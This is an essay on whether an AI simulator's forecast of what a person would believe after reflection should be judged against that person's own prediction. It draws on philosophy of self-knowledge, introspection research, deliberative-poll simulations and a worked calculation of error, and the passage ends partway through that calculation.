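# Should an AI's prediction of what a person would believe on reflection be judged by the person's own prediction?

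## What is predicted, and what the person's own standard could mean

A language model with enough information about a person can answer questions in that person's place. Researchers call such a system a digital twin. In most published tests, the model receives a person's past responses or an interview transcript and predicts their answer to another ordinary survey question. It is harder to predict what the person would believe after learning more and taking time to think, but a digital twin can be asked to do this too. People also make such predictions about themselves, and the two predictions can differ.

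The disagreement matters when someone wants to act on a person's considered view without waiting for the person to reach it. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose a language model, fine-tuned on one user's writing and behavior, that would infer the user's values and advise on moral decisions. They also point to a proposal for predicting the treatment preferences of patients who have lost the capacity to decide. In both uses, someone has to decide whether to judge the model's forecast by the person's or the person's by the model's.

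Suppose an interviewer asks Ana whether, after a month of reading and discussion, she would give people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today. Ana predicts that she would not. A language model, given her answers to a long questionnaire and the transcript of a two-hour interview, predicts with 80% confidence that she would. Ana has not done the month of reading and discussion, and she may never do it.

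### The terms, in Ana's case

The language model here is a *simulator*, an AI system that is given information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. The amount of information varies a good deal. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 1,052 Americans whose builders pasted the transcript of each person's two-hour interview, about 6,500 words, directly into the prompt. The paper calls every twin a lossy representation by design, since no set of inputs fully captures anyone. Ana's simulator has such gaps too, and her transcript may not mention the far future at all.

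*Population data*, meaning the answers and conduct of other people, fills the gaps. If most people who resemble Ana on forty other questions moved towards equal weight after discussing it, that is evidence about Ana, although none of it comes from her. Such data can support a forecast to some extent. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked each which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested simulated answers to personality questionnaires and found that in many configurations they stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default, so a low average error did not show that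 the model had captured the individual. Ana may fairly ask how much of the 80% reflects her in particular and how much reflects people in general.

Ana's "no" is a *self-prediction*, a forecast of what she would believe after reflection. (The term also covers forecasts of what a person will believe later, whether or not they reflect.) A self-prediction can differ from what she believes now, though the two are easy to confuse. She could believe today that far-future people count for less but expect a month's reading to change her mind, or believe they count equally but expect to abandon that view after thinking through the sacrifices that would require.

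Both forecasts are about Ana's *reflective view*, the view she would hold after informed, unhurried and uncoerced thought. Two related ideas differ from this. The first is the self a person aspires to be. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, sketches an adviser that keeps one model of its user at present and another of this aspirational self. An aspiration is different from a forecast, because Ana might aspire to impartiality and still doubt that any amount of reading would make her impartial. The second is *reflective endorsement*, a person's approval of a value or choice after such thought. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to a whole course of events, considering how far the person still supports it given the preferences they have at the end. Ana could finish her month believing in equal weight and yet object to how she got there, say because her discussion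 group never heard the best arguments on the other side.

*First-person authority* is the presumption that other people should accept what a person sincerely says about their own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes this from the claims that people know their own minds especially securely and that they have a special method of knowing them. On an approach that some philosophers trace to Wittgenstein, the authority is a matter of social and linguistic practice. On this view, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has, in ordinary circumstances, misunderstood how such talk works.

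It is less clear whether the presumption applies to Ana's forecast. She is describing her present mind when she says "I don't give far-future people equal weight," but "I wouldn't after a month of reading" is a prediction about a state of mind she has not yet reached. A friend could reply "I think you would" without obviously misunderstanding anything.

### Four things a forecast could be about

A forecast about Ana could concern her view now, later, after she has actually spent time reflecting, or under idealised conditions that never occur. The evidence that could show the forecast wrong is different in each case.

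A person's present view is the easiest to check. Researchers withhold some of her answers, have the simulator predict them, and compare the two. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) did this with a public dataset of 2,058 US participants, treating their actual answers as the gold standard. Those answers are the person's own, but they are not her forecast of what she would believe on reflection. The check also relies on what people say about themselves, and they can be wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes Kate, whose therapist has told her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes this, but she in fact trusts her mother. A simulator could mislead someone in the same way, which is a problem for testing simulators by asking people who have been listening to them.

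Ana's later view is whatever she will hold at some future date, whether she gets there through reading, a new job, or a persuasive friend. An interviewer can check a forecast of it by asking her again later, but only if the forecaster named a date, because her answer next month may differ from her answer in two years. Giubilini and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts how a user's priorities would shift after major life events, an extension they call highly speculative. A correct forecast of this kind does not show whether the later view is a considered one, because people's views can change without reflection.

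Ana's view after an actual period of reflection can be checked only if she does the reflecting. The closest large-scale practice to her month of reflection is the deliberative poll, which *DeliberationBench* (2026) credits to the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, bring them together in small groups, let them question competing experts, and then poll them again. Substantial shifts in average opinion are not unusual.

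Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used one such poll to test simulators. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, the share for resuming was 57.0% at the outset, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers used each of six language models to build 498 agents from real first-wave survey records. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. All six models ended with a majority for halting, and none reproduced the panel's final share. Every model correctly identified that the real panel had recommended resuming when asked directly, without a persona, so the failure was not due to missing information about the outcome.

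The result counts against those simulators, but it bears less on Ana's, because each Korean agent was given only an age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation, far less than a two-hour interview provides. The researchers also had individual records for only the first wave, so they could compare group shares but not track particular people. The Korean panel's share moved only from 59.3% to 59.2%, but a fair number of people could have changed their minds in both directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polling events and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of simply shifting together. Testing the forecast about Ana therefore requires her own answers from before and after her month.

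Her view under idealised conditions is something different, and some philosophers define a person's good by it. According to full information accounts, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, what is good for Ana is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. Rosati (1995), a critic of such accounts, describes their ideal in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* as a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives. The AI safety literature has a collective version, coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2004. It is what humanity would want if it were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. *Position* (2026) criticises this criterion for requiring a solution to the whole extrapolation problem first.

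Nobody will ever interview the fully informed Ana, so neither Ana's forecast of her answer nor the simulator's can be tested directly. A good record of predicting Ana's present views, or her views after months of actual reading, would support a forecast about the idealised Ana only with an independent argument that the idealised case resembles the tested ones.

So Ana and the simulator may not disagree, and both could be right. She might be predicting what she would believe after a real month, in which she has a job and skims half the reading, while the model's 80% is for a month of careful study.

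### What it would mean for her forecast to be the standard

Suppose both forecasts are about Ana's view after an actual month, with the same reading and the same hours. Calling her self-prediction "the standard" could still mean any of the following.

| Sense | What it claims | If Ana predicted no, and after the month says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A simulator is right when it matches her forecast | The simulator was wrong all the same |
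| Upper limit | No simulator can be more accurate than she is | She has one miss; a long run of misses that a simulator avoided would refute the claim |
| Minimum | A simulator must be at least as accurate as she is before anyone uses it | The simulator has one success towards qualifying |
| Final say | Her forecast governs action, whoever is more accurate | Nothing changes, since the claim was never about accuracy |

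The target sense looks odd when we can wait a month and see what Ana believes, because it counts the simulator as wrong even though it predicted the view she turned out to have. The target sense also implies the upper limit, because if accuracy consists in matching Ana's prediction, nothing can be more accurate than Ana. But someone can accept the upper limit and reject the target sense. They might think no simulator will beat Ana because she remembers how she has changed her mind before, and no transcript holds as much, while granting that she sometimes mispredicts her own views.

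Another standard for simulators is retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later. It involves no prediction, so a simulator that comes close to it hasn't been shown to come close to Ana's self-prediction.

The minimum is a rule about when to use a simulator. Applying it requires people's forecasts about themselves alongside what they later came to believe, and tests of digital twins do not routinely collect this evidence. A simulator that meets the minimum could be far more accurate than Ana. If the upper limit also applied, only a simulator exactly as accurate as Ana could pass.

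A single month can't test either the minimum or the upper limit. If 80% confidence is well placed, about twenty of a hundred forecasts made with that confidence should fail, so Ana ending the month unmoved doesn't show that the simulator was wrong to assign 80%. The comparison needs many questions or many people. Results from many people may not apply to Ana, though, because she may be unusually good at predicting herself. A simulator could predict most people better than they predict themselves and still do worse than she does.

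Who should have the final say is a separate question from who forecasts best. Imagine that Ana sets up a standing donation to follow the view she would reach on reflection, because she cannot spare a month to reflect. She might concede that the simulator has the better record and still insist that her money follow her own forecast. Giubilini and colleagues allow for this in their design, which lets the user reject the system's assessment after seeing the reasons and the degree of confidence behind it. Lang wants an adviser with more authority than a flatterer and less than a substitute decision-maker. Conversely, a trustee could believe that nobody will ever forecast Ana's views better than she does, and still refuse to act on her forecast if doing so would wrong somebody else.

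### The main positions

Defenders of the person's authority often rely on agentialism, the view that people know their own attitudes by making up their minds, not by observing themselves. *Listening to algorithms* (2025) argues on this basis that there is something out of place in handing inquiry into one's own mind to an AI system. Opponents hold that a system with data on many other people can predict Ana's views better than she can, and iHub's research project *Do algorithms know better?* starts from the challenge such systems pose to the liberal idea that individuals know best. In *Better than they know themselves?*, Razinsky (2023) grants that algorithmic knowledge of people can outperform their own but denies that this makes it better than self-understanding, which he considers different in kind. Others doubt that there is always a single reflective view to be right about. Carlsmith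 (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that a person cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in idealised conditions, and has to create a self, often in the here and now. Someone could also accept that the simulator is perfectly accurate and still hold that overriding Ana for her own good would be paternalism, which accuracy alone does not justify.

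## The case for letting the person's own prediction set the standard

Defenders of Ana's forecast start from her first-person authority over her present views, which most people already grant. Whether that authority extends to a view she has not formed yet depends on why she has it.

### Davidson on knowing what one means

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, asks why we presume that a speaker is right when she sincerely attributes a belief, desire or intention to her present self, but don't presume this when somebody else attributes it to her. His explanation, first published in 1984, is based on how we interpret speech. Suppose Ana says "people in the far future matter less," and both she and the interviewer know that she holds this sentence true. The interviewer still has to work out, from the rest of what she says and does, whether she means that far-future people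 have weaker moral claims or only that she rarely thinks about them. Ana doesn't have to infer what she means. Her words mean what they do largely because she regularly uses them that way, so she cannot be generally wrong about their meaning. If she knows that she holds the sentence true, and knows what it means, she knows what she believes.

She can still be wrong. Davidson points out that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the clues she has given her listener, and she can misjudge those clues. He also denies that either of them knows the meaning in some special or mysterious way.

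Ana also said, "I wouldn't give them equal weight after a month of reading." On Davidson's explanation, she has authority over what she means by this and whether she believes it, so the interviewer has no grounds for telling her that she secretly expects to change her mind. But knowing what her own words mean does not help her predict whether she will change it.

### Moran on making up one's mind

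Moran (2001), in *Authority and Estrangement*, ties the authority to something people do. He starts from an observation that the encyclopedia entry *Self-Knowledge* illustrates with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same facts as she would if asked whether there will be one. Likewise, when the interviewer asks Ana whether she believes that far-future people count equally, she thinks about far-future people rather than searching her memory for signs of the belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her mind to the question about the world.

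According to Moran, logic does not guarantee that people can answer in this way, and sometimes they can't. If the therapist in the encyclopedia's example were right, Kate might conclude from her own behaviour that she distrusts her mother, yet find nothing to distrust when she thinks about her mother. She could attribute the distrust to herself but not avow it, that is, state it as an attitude she stands behind. Moran treats transparency as a demand on rational people. Someone who meets it takes her belief to be up to her and settled by reasons, and her answer is a commitment.

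Moran then imagines a person in an ideal version of Kate's position, who reads her own attitudes off their symptoms. Even if her readings were spontaneous, certain and reliable, she would still lack what avowal provides. He concludes that no improvement in such access makes up for losing the authority to speak for one's own attitudes.

A perfect simulator would put Ana in exactly this position, so on Moran's view no degree of accuracy could give the simulator her authority. But if she would keep her authority even when the simulator was perfectly reliable, that authority does not consist in being more reliable, and her defenders cannot use it as evidence that she is.

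### Deciding and predicting

A case that Moran takes from Jean-Paul Sartre extends the argument from present views to future ones. A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop. When he next faces the gaming table, he can look at yesterday's resolution as a psychological fact about himself and ask how likely it is to hold. But no amount of evidence about the resolution will keep him from the table. He has to resolve again. Moran thinks the gambler can go wrong either by using the evidence as an excuse ("I'm a gambler, so I'll gamble") or by proclaiming his freedom as if he had no history. For the person himself, the question of what to do still comes before the question of what he will probably do.

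Ana's forecast can be read in the same two ways. She might ask how a person with her history usually responds to a month of argument. Or she might think about what we owe to people who do not exist yet and base her forecast on her conclusion. If her later view will be her own decision, then forecasting it purely from evidence makes her what Moran calls a "mere bystander" to it. He describes a related failure, in which someone deliberates, reaches a conclusion and then treats it as one more piece of evidence about herself. He compares this to settling a question with a coin flip and then flipping again to make sure. The first flip could settle the question only because she accepted it as decisive, and by flipping again she shows that she no longer does.

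Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), applies this idea to people who promise or resolve to do something that the evidence suggests they won't do. For example, a smoker might resolve to quit, knowing that most people who try fail. Her resolution looks insincere if she follows the statistics and expects to fail, but she looks irrational if she expects to succeed. Marušić answers that because quitting is up to her, she may settle whether she will quit by weighing her reasons for quitting. Her belief that she will quit can therefore be rational even though an onlooker with the same statistics should doubt it. If her husband asks whether she will really quit, he wants her to make up her mind, since he could have looked up the odds himself.

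That carries over badly to Ana, so it doesn't give her "no" a standing that no simulator could match. Quitting is an action, and a resolution to quit is part of how people quit. But a resolution to stay unconvinced for a month, whatever the reading contains, would prevent the reflection that the forecast is about. Ana can resolve to finish the reading, give both sides a fair hearing and act on what she concludes. Her word on those matters is partly a decision, so the simulator is predicting something that she settles. She has to leave only her conclusion open, because otherwise the month would have no point.

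### The unease about asking an algorithm

In *Listening to algorithms*, the philosopher Casey Doyle tries to explain why people feel uneasy leaving questions about their own minds to an AI system, and draws a parallel with criminal law. In a standard example from the philosophy of evidence, a hundred prisoners are in a yard, ninety-nine of them attack a guard, and nobody can tell who stood aside. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to have taken part, but most people think a court should not convict one of them on that figure alone. Doyle holds that in both settings people feel entitled to count as an exception to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence.

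The paper then adopts agentialism as an account of first-person authority that would justify the feeling. This choice is understandable. The conclusions of people like Ana show how such people tend to think, but on the agentialist account, Ana's view depends on how she assesses the reasons, and she has not finished assessing them.

The argument starts from the unease and ends at agentialism, so a reader who feels no unease has little reason to accept its conclusion. The entitlement is also compatible with the algorithm being right. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners are guilty, and every one of them may demand better evidence. Ana could likewise claim to be treated as a possible exception and then turn out to be typical. The parallel also fits population data much better than it fits her two-hour interview, which is evidence about her in particular, as a fingerprint would be.

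Philosophers of law disagree about what the prisoners' complaint is. Renée Jorgensen, writing on police use of crime statistics, interprets the right to be "treated as an individual" as an entitlement to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On her account, this right allows statistical prediction, but it requires that citizens can anticipate which variables the authorities will use and can deliberately avoid them, and it forbids treating unchosen properties as evidence of lawbreaking. If Jorgensen is right, Ana has no complaint on this ground about a forecast kept in a researcher's file, but she might have one, by analogy, if a trustee redirected her money because of her age.

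Courts already provide an example of ignoring the complaint. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes describes how statistical predictions displace knowledge of a person's intentions and motives as judges turn to algorithms. The rationale is that behavioural data predict best when the person has had no chance to shape them consciously, so her testimony loses its standing too.

Some of the unease would also arise with a human predictor. Doyle's earlier paper, *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind* (2019), argues that there is something second-rate about taking any other person's word on one's own beliefs and similar attitudes, because first-person knowledge of an attitude includes seeing why it makes sense from one's own point of view. A sister who knows Ana well could correctly tell her that she will come round, but Ana would still not see why. She would have the same problem with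 the simulator's 80%, and even a perfectly accurate forecast could leave her without that understanding.

### Razinsky on what the algorithm misses

Razinsky argues that understanding something about yourself changes it, though he does not claim that people are whatever they take themselves to be. His example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay and wonders whether an algorithm that tracked his eye movements on a beach could have detected it when he was 14. Razinsky accepts that it could have detected something before Harari did, but denies that this was the homosexuality of the 21-year-old. In his view, coming to understand himself as gay, with whatever resistance or relief that involved, is part of what being gay is for Harari, so an algorithm that skips this process also misses part of the result.

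Harari's case was imaginary, but something similar has happened. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* describes a woman whose Netflix and Spotify recommendations seemed to reflect her bisexuality before she had recognised it. The column's writer concludes that the videos did not make her bisexual, and that the system had made inferences she later found accurate.

Razinsky has a strong case that Ana cannot know, without living through the change, what equal weight would mean to her, which earlier convictions she would have to give up for it, or how she would feel about her grandchildren afterwards. But the simulator doesn't need any of this if it only has to predict whether she will answer yes or no on a particular day, just as the streaming service didn't.

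Razinsky's argument is also hard to reconcile with any claim that Ana is the better forecaster. He describes self-knowledge as partial and biased, and regards those failures as essential to being a subject. If self-understanding and algorithmic knowledge are different in kind, hers can't be ranked higher either. Her prediction and the AI's can be compared on the narrow yes-or-no question, but his argument doesn't show which would be more accurate.

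### The view she has not formed

The main objection to extending first-person authority to forecasts is that forecasts concern a future fact. Davidson limits the presumption of authority to the present self, and so does Doyle, who is sympathetic to agentialism. Doyle's *There's Something About Authority* (2021) holds that when someone ascribes a current conscious mental state to herself in speech, there is a presumption that what she says is true, and anyone who wants to defeat it must be able to explain what has led her astray. Barz criticises even this restricted formulation, arguing in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority* that nobody has yet stated the authority in a way that is both correct and philosophically significant.

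An agentialist can reply that a reflective view is an unusual sort of future fact. Suppose Ana says, "After a month of fair and careful thought I would conclude that far-future people count equally. They don't, though." Something is wrong with this, even though it isn't a contradiction, much as with G. E. Moore's example of a person who says that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it. If Ana expects the month to improve her judgement, then learning what she would conclude already gives her evidence about whether far-future people count equally, and not only about her own psychology.

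A simple calculation shows how much accepting the simulator's forecast constrains Ana's present view. Let *c* be her present confidence that equal weight is correct, and *C* her confidence at the end of the month, which she does not know yet. If she expects to change her mind only by responding well to what she learns, *c* should equal the average of the values *C* might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she accepts the forecast, understood as an 80% chance that *C* will end above 0.5. That average must then exceed 0.8 × 0.5, so *c* must be above 0.4. If she is only 20% confident today, she cannot accept the forecast and leave her view unchanged, because 20% confidence is coherent only with a chance of less than 40% that *C* will end above 0.5. She has to raise her confidence, reject the forecast, or decide that the month would change her mind in a way she doesn't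 trust, such as through the influence of a charismatic discussion leader.

The principle behind this calculation is one of a family that philosophers call Reflection, and it does not always hold. *Deference done better* shows that such principles become inconsistent when the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether it deserves deference. Ana at the end of the month may well be modest about how carefully she read. So the figures describe the ideal case, and a real Ana could reasonably depart from them somewhat.

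The agentialist reply shows that Ana cannot take in a forecast of her reflective view as a spectator, but not that her own forecast is right. Her present confidence conflicts with the simulator's 80%, and either could be mistaken. She is also answering with the reasons she has now, and the arguments she will meet in the third week might be ones she has never heard and so cannot yet deliberate on.

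Agentialism itself creates a further difficulty. If Ana's authority lies in making up her mind, then she exercises it when she reaches her conclusion at the end of the month. The Ana who says yes after all that reading has the authority over her view on that day, and today's Ana cannot overrule her in advance.

### The empiricists' objections

Some philosophers reject agentialism even for present beliefs. According to *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show* (Andreotta, 2022), agentialists need their claim to hold only in the cases that matter most. Empiricists accept that rationality is generally important but hold that empirical justification is always enough for self-knowledge. Gilbert Ryle earlier held that people's knowledge of themselves differs from their neighbours' knowledge of them at most in degree, because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour.

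Andreotta sides with the agentialists. He argues that if people could know their attitudes only in the empiricist way, they would be estranged from them, as if watching films of their own inner lives, and that people are not normally in that position. He finds the empiricist Brie Gertler's reply to this charge unsuccessful. Moran reports in his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* that two of his commentators asked what is supposed to be wrong with being a spectator of one's own attitudes, and whether adopting that position already means evading responsibility for them.

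The charge of estrangement has much less force against forecasts. Something is wrong with a person who can tell what she believes about her mother only by watching herself, but a person who says "I'll probably agree with whichever book I read last, I always do" is being sensible. Corbi (2007) helps explain why, arguing that Moran separates deliberation from self-observation too sharply and that much of what Moran treats as movement between the two happens within deliberation. Ana might notice from her record how easily the last book sways her, and decide to read the strongest opposing book at the end of the month. She would be using evidence about herself while still making up her own mind, and she could use the simulator's forecast in the same way.

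The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, quoted in Winokur (2022), argues that if people had to infer their beliefs and goals from their own behaviour, it would usually be more efficient for others to draw the inference than to wait and ask. He meant this to show how useful it is that people know their present minds more directly, but it also raises a problem for Ana's forecast. If her "no" is an inference from how she has reacted to arguments before, the interviewer has little reason to give it special standing over other forecasts from evidence. He should go with whichever forecaster has the better evidence and the better record. Her "no" avoids this objection only to the extent that it is a decision, and she cannot decide in advance what an open-minded month will lead her to think.

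In *Opacity*, Russell looks for a position between two groups of philosophers. The first holds that a person's claims about her own mind have authority because making up that mind is her responsibility. The second is sceptical that people have more than a little privileged self-knowledge, if any, because experiments show people misidentifying their own reasons. The first group fears that this scepticism would turn responsible agents into patients for others to manage. Russell thinks people can take responsibility for their minds while accepting that much in them is hidden. *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes a similar view of authenticity. It accepts that people partly create themselves but points out that they need to understand themselves to do it well. It remarks that trying to become a person suited to pursuits one naturally avoids would be strange.

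On this middle position, Ana can admit that she is bad at predicting where an argument will take her, and even ask a simulator for help, without giving up her responsibility for what she ends up believing.

### Accuracy and the final say

Treating Ana's forecast as the target is the weakest way to make it the standard. A simulator would then have to match what she says today, but the agentialist argument gives authority over her later view to the later Ana who holds it.

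The upper limit needs evidence that Davidson, Moran and Doyle don't provide. They explain why her word has special standing, but they don't compare the accuracy of her forecasts with that of anyone else's. She may have some advantage in practice, because she has her memories and knows whether she intends to do the reading at all. John Stuart Mill's claim that people know their own case best describes this kind of advantage. But these are advantages in evidence, so a simulator with enough evidence could predict better than she does. The minimum is a sensible precaution against bad simulators, and an empiricist could adopt it as readily as an agentialist.

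There is much better support for giving Ana the final say. If she will have to answer for the view, she has a claim to decide what anyone does on the basis of it, and Moran's argument explains why she would keep that claim even if a rival predictor were accurate. Doyle's parallel supports the same conclusion, since a prisoner who objects to the 99% figure is objecting to being convicted on it.

*Deference done better* presents a challenge even here. On its account, deferring to someone's opinions means preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of one's own. Ana wants her standing donation to follow her own forecast even if the simulator's is better. But if she defers to the simulator on what she would conclude, and the donation is meant to track what she would conclude, she should prefer that the money follow the simulator's forecast.

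She has two answers. The first is that the principle concerns what she should prefer, not who may act if she refuses. A trustee who thinks her refusal irrational can argue with her, but that doesn't entitle him to move her money. The second is that she has changed the purpose of the donation. She might decide to give according to what she can endorse today, for the reasons she has now, and to change the instruction if she ever does the reading. She is entitled to make that decision, but she would no longer be trying to follow her reflective view, so she couldn't defend it by saying that she knows best what that view would be.

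None of this helps much when the person can't make the decision. The patients in the proposal that Giubilini and colleagues discuss have lost the capacity to decide about their treatment, so they can't endorse a prediction either. Their doctors have only what the patients said earlier and a prediction made without them.

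## The case that a simulator can know better

Even though Ana has authority over her own mind, someone else might predict what she would believe on reflection more accurately than she can. Those who think a simulator could do this argue that Ana can't observe much of what influences her and that other people have already encountered the arguments she would consider. They also argue on statistical grounds that combining her prediction with information about others gives a smaller average error than using her prediction alone.

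### What people cannot observe in themselves

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of...*, argues that people use a single mental faculty to work out what anyone believes or wants, including themselves. Ana has more evidence about herself than about others, because she can hear her inner speech and picture things in her mind, but she still has to interpret that evidence. If the words "that's a good point" run through her head, she concludes that the argument has persuaded her, much as she would conclude that it had persuaded a friend who said them aloud. She interprets the words so quickly that she doesn't notice doing it.

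Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which psychologists have students write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. The experimenters lead some students to think they have little choice, while others sign a form saying that they freely agree. Afterwards only the students who think they chose freely report a different attitude, and some move from strong opposition to mild support. The two groups' arguments typically do not differ in quality. Carruthers thinks the students who signed feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and pick whichever answer makes the essay look less harmful. If the first question is how important tuition fees are, they call the subject unimportant, and then report as much opposition as before. He argues that a student with direct access to her real opinion would realise she was lying, which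 ought to make her feel worse.

The psychologist Timothy Wilson also thinks that introspection misses a great deal. Times Higher Education's *Turn around to find who you really are* (2003), a review of his book *Strangers to Ourselves*, describes what he calls the adaptive unconscious, a second seat of personality that introspection cannot uncover. Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn's 2004 survey of the research, *Self-Knowledge*, attributes the difficulty of knowing oneself to personal motives and to the way the mind is built. People can even lose track of a decision they have just made. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe experiments on "choice blindness," in which people choose one thing, receive another and fail to notice.

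People would disown some of these influences if they knew about them. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris gives the example of elections, where the candidate listed first on the ballot may gain several points of vote share, although hardly anyone would cite the order of names as a reason for their vote. He warns that well-known findings in social psychology have failed to replicate, but thinks the general pattern does not depend on any one of them. If the order of Ana's readings affected her conclusion in the same way, her forecast would not account for it. Someone could measure the effect using records from several groups that had read the same texts in different orders.

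All this counts against the idea that Ana's access to her own mind guarantees that her forecast is right, but it doesn't show that anyone else has better access. Carruthers grants that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable. A philosopher commenting on his essay replied that the experiments show self-knowledge to be uncertain, but that it would take more to show that people are as unreliable about themselves as about others. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind*, a review of the book in which Carruthers develops the theory, explains that people may have to interpret their own minds and still be right about them more often than others are, because they can get the evidence more easily. Carruthers answers in the book that more evidence does not always make a conclusion more reliable.

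Opacity is also a problem for the simulator. If Ana misreads her own attitudes, she will have misreported them in her questionnaire and her interview. The simulator can correct for this only if it also has records of what she does, or if other people's records show how answers like hers tend to be mistaken.

The best recent evidence on the other side is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine features varying each time, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices. For homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another; for films it was 0.57. Decision scientists had predicted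 0.44 for homes. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. Participants' own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as observers' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films.

Ana therefore probably knows things about her own thinking that an observer can't work out by watching her. But Morris and colleagues treated the fitted model's weights as the correct ones, so their study could not have shown that anyone knew her own weights better than the model did. It compared people with other people, and the task was to describe choices they had just made, not to forecast a change of mind. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, explained the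 differences. So if Ana feels that she knows herself well, that is poor evidence that she does.

### Arguments she has not met

Even if Ana knew her present mind perfectly, she would not know how she will respond to arguments she has not read. Imagining them in detail wouldn't help, because if she knew exactly which argument in the third week would convince her, and why, it would already have convinced her. Another forecaster doesn't have this problem. A teacher, for example, can know that a certain chapter changes most students' minds without finding the chapter convincing.

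People who have already done the reading can therefore supply evidence that Ana lacks, much as someone who has taken a job can tell an applicant what it is like. Suppose that 200 people who initially gave the same answers as Ana went through the same month, and that 130 of them came to accept equal weight. Suppose also that 128 of the 200 had predicted beforehand, as Ana does, that they would not accept it. If 65 of those 128 later did, 51% of the people who made Ana's forecast were wrong.

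Without her forecast, the best estimate of the chance that Ana would come to accept equal weight is 65%. Her "no" lowers it to 51%, so her forecast is evidence, but in this invented group it is far too weak to justify confidence that she won't change her mind. Ana could not have worked this out by examining herself, because it depends on what happened to other people who felt as sure as she does.

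However, the comparison is reliable only if the records follow the same individuals from before the month to after it, and the researchers who simulated the Korean nuclear panel lacked such records. People who volunteer for a month of moral philosophy may be unusually open to it, and those who drop out may be the ones it wasn't persuading. The 130 may also have changed their minds because a discussion leader was charming, in which case their conduct is evidence about what Ana would later believe, but not about what she would believe on reflection.

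Ana may also have evidence that none of the records contain. Perhaps she took a philosophy course ten years ago, read several of the same authors and was unmoved, but the interviewer never asked about it. A forecaster who ignored her "no" would lose whatever evidence it was based on, so it makes sense to combine her answer with the records.

### Why an average can beat her forecast

Let *v* be the view Ana would hold after the month, on a scale from 0 (she completely rejects equal weight) to 10 (she completely accepts it). Her own forecast, *s*, is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too high as too low, and its errors have a variance of 4, so a typical miss is about 2 points. The views that people in her group reach after the month vary around the group mean, *m*, also with a variance of 4. A predictor combines the two sources, giving weight *w* to her forecast and the rest to the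 group mean:

forecast = *ws* + (1 − *w*)*m*

If Ana's errors are unrelated to how far she is from the group mean, the mean squared error across the group is

4*w*² + 4(1 − *w*)²

The error is 4 whether the predictor repeats each person's forecast (*w* = 1) or gives everyone the group mean (*w* = 0). It is lowest at *w* = 0.5, where it is 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging the forecast and the group mean halves the error because their errors have different causes, so a forecast that is too high is often offset by a group mean that is too low.

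The right weight depends on how well people predict themselves. If the variance of their errors were 1 instead of 4, the best weight on their own forecasts would be 0.8, and the mean squared error would fall only from 1 to 0.8. A predictor that still used equal weights would have a mean squared error of 1.25, which is worse than that of the unadjusted forecasts. So a simulator needs more than data about other people to improve on a person's own forecast. Its designers also need to know how accurate such forecasts are, which they can learn only by comparing earlier forecasts with outcomes.

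A well-calibrated predictor weights each source by how reliable it has proved. If nothing else helps, it can set *w* to 1 and repeat Ana's forecast, so it should do at least as well as self-prediction on average, and better whenever the group data contain information people have not already used in their own forecasts. Self-prediction is therefore not, in principle, an upper limit on accuracy. Ana could match the predictor by looking up the group mean and doing the averaging herself, but she would then be relying on the population data that were supposed to be inferior to her own view of herself.

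The calculation gives less support to the simulator Ana actually faces, which has her questionnaire and interview but not necessarily her forecast. In the example, a predictor that knew only the group mean did no better than she did. Only measuring the simulator's accuracy would show whether an interview can compensate for the lack of a forecast.

### The person far from the average

The improvement from 4 to 2 is an average over the group. For a person whose view after the month would be *d* points from the group mean, equal weighting gives a mean squared error of 1 + *d*²/4, compared with 4 for her own forecast.

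| Distance of her true later view from the group mean | Her forecast alone | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 points | 4 | about 4 |
| 4 points | 4 | 5 |
| 6 points | 4 | 10 |

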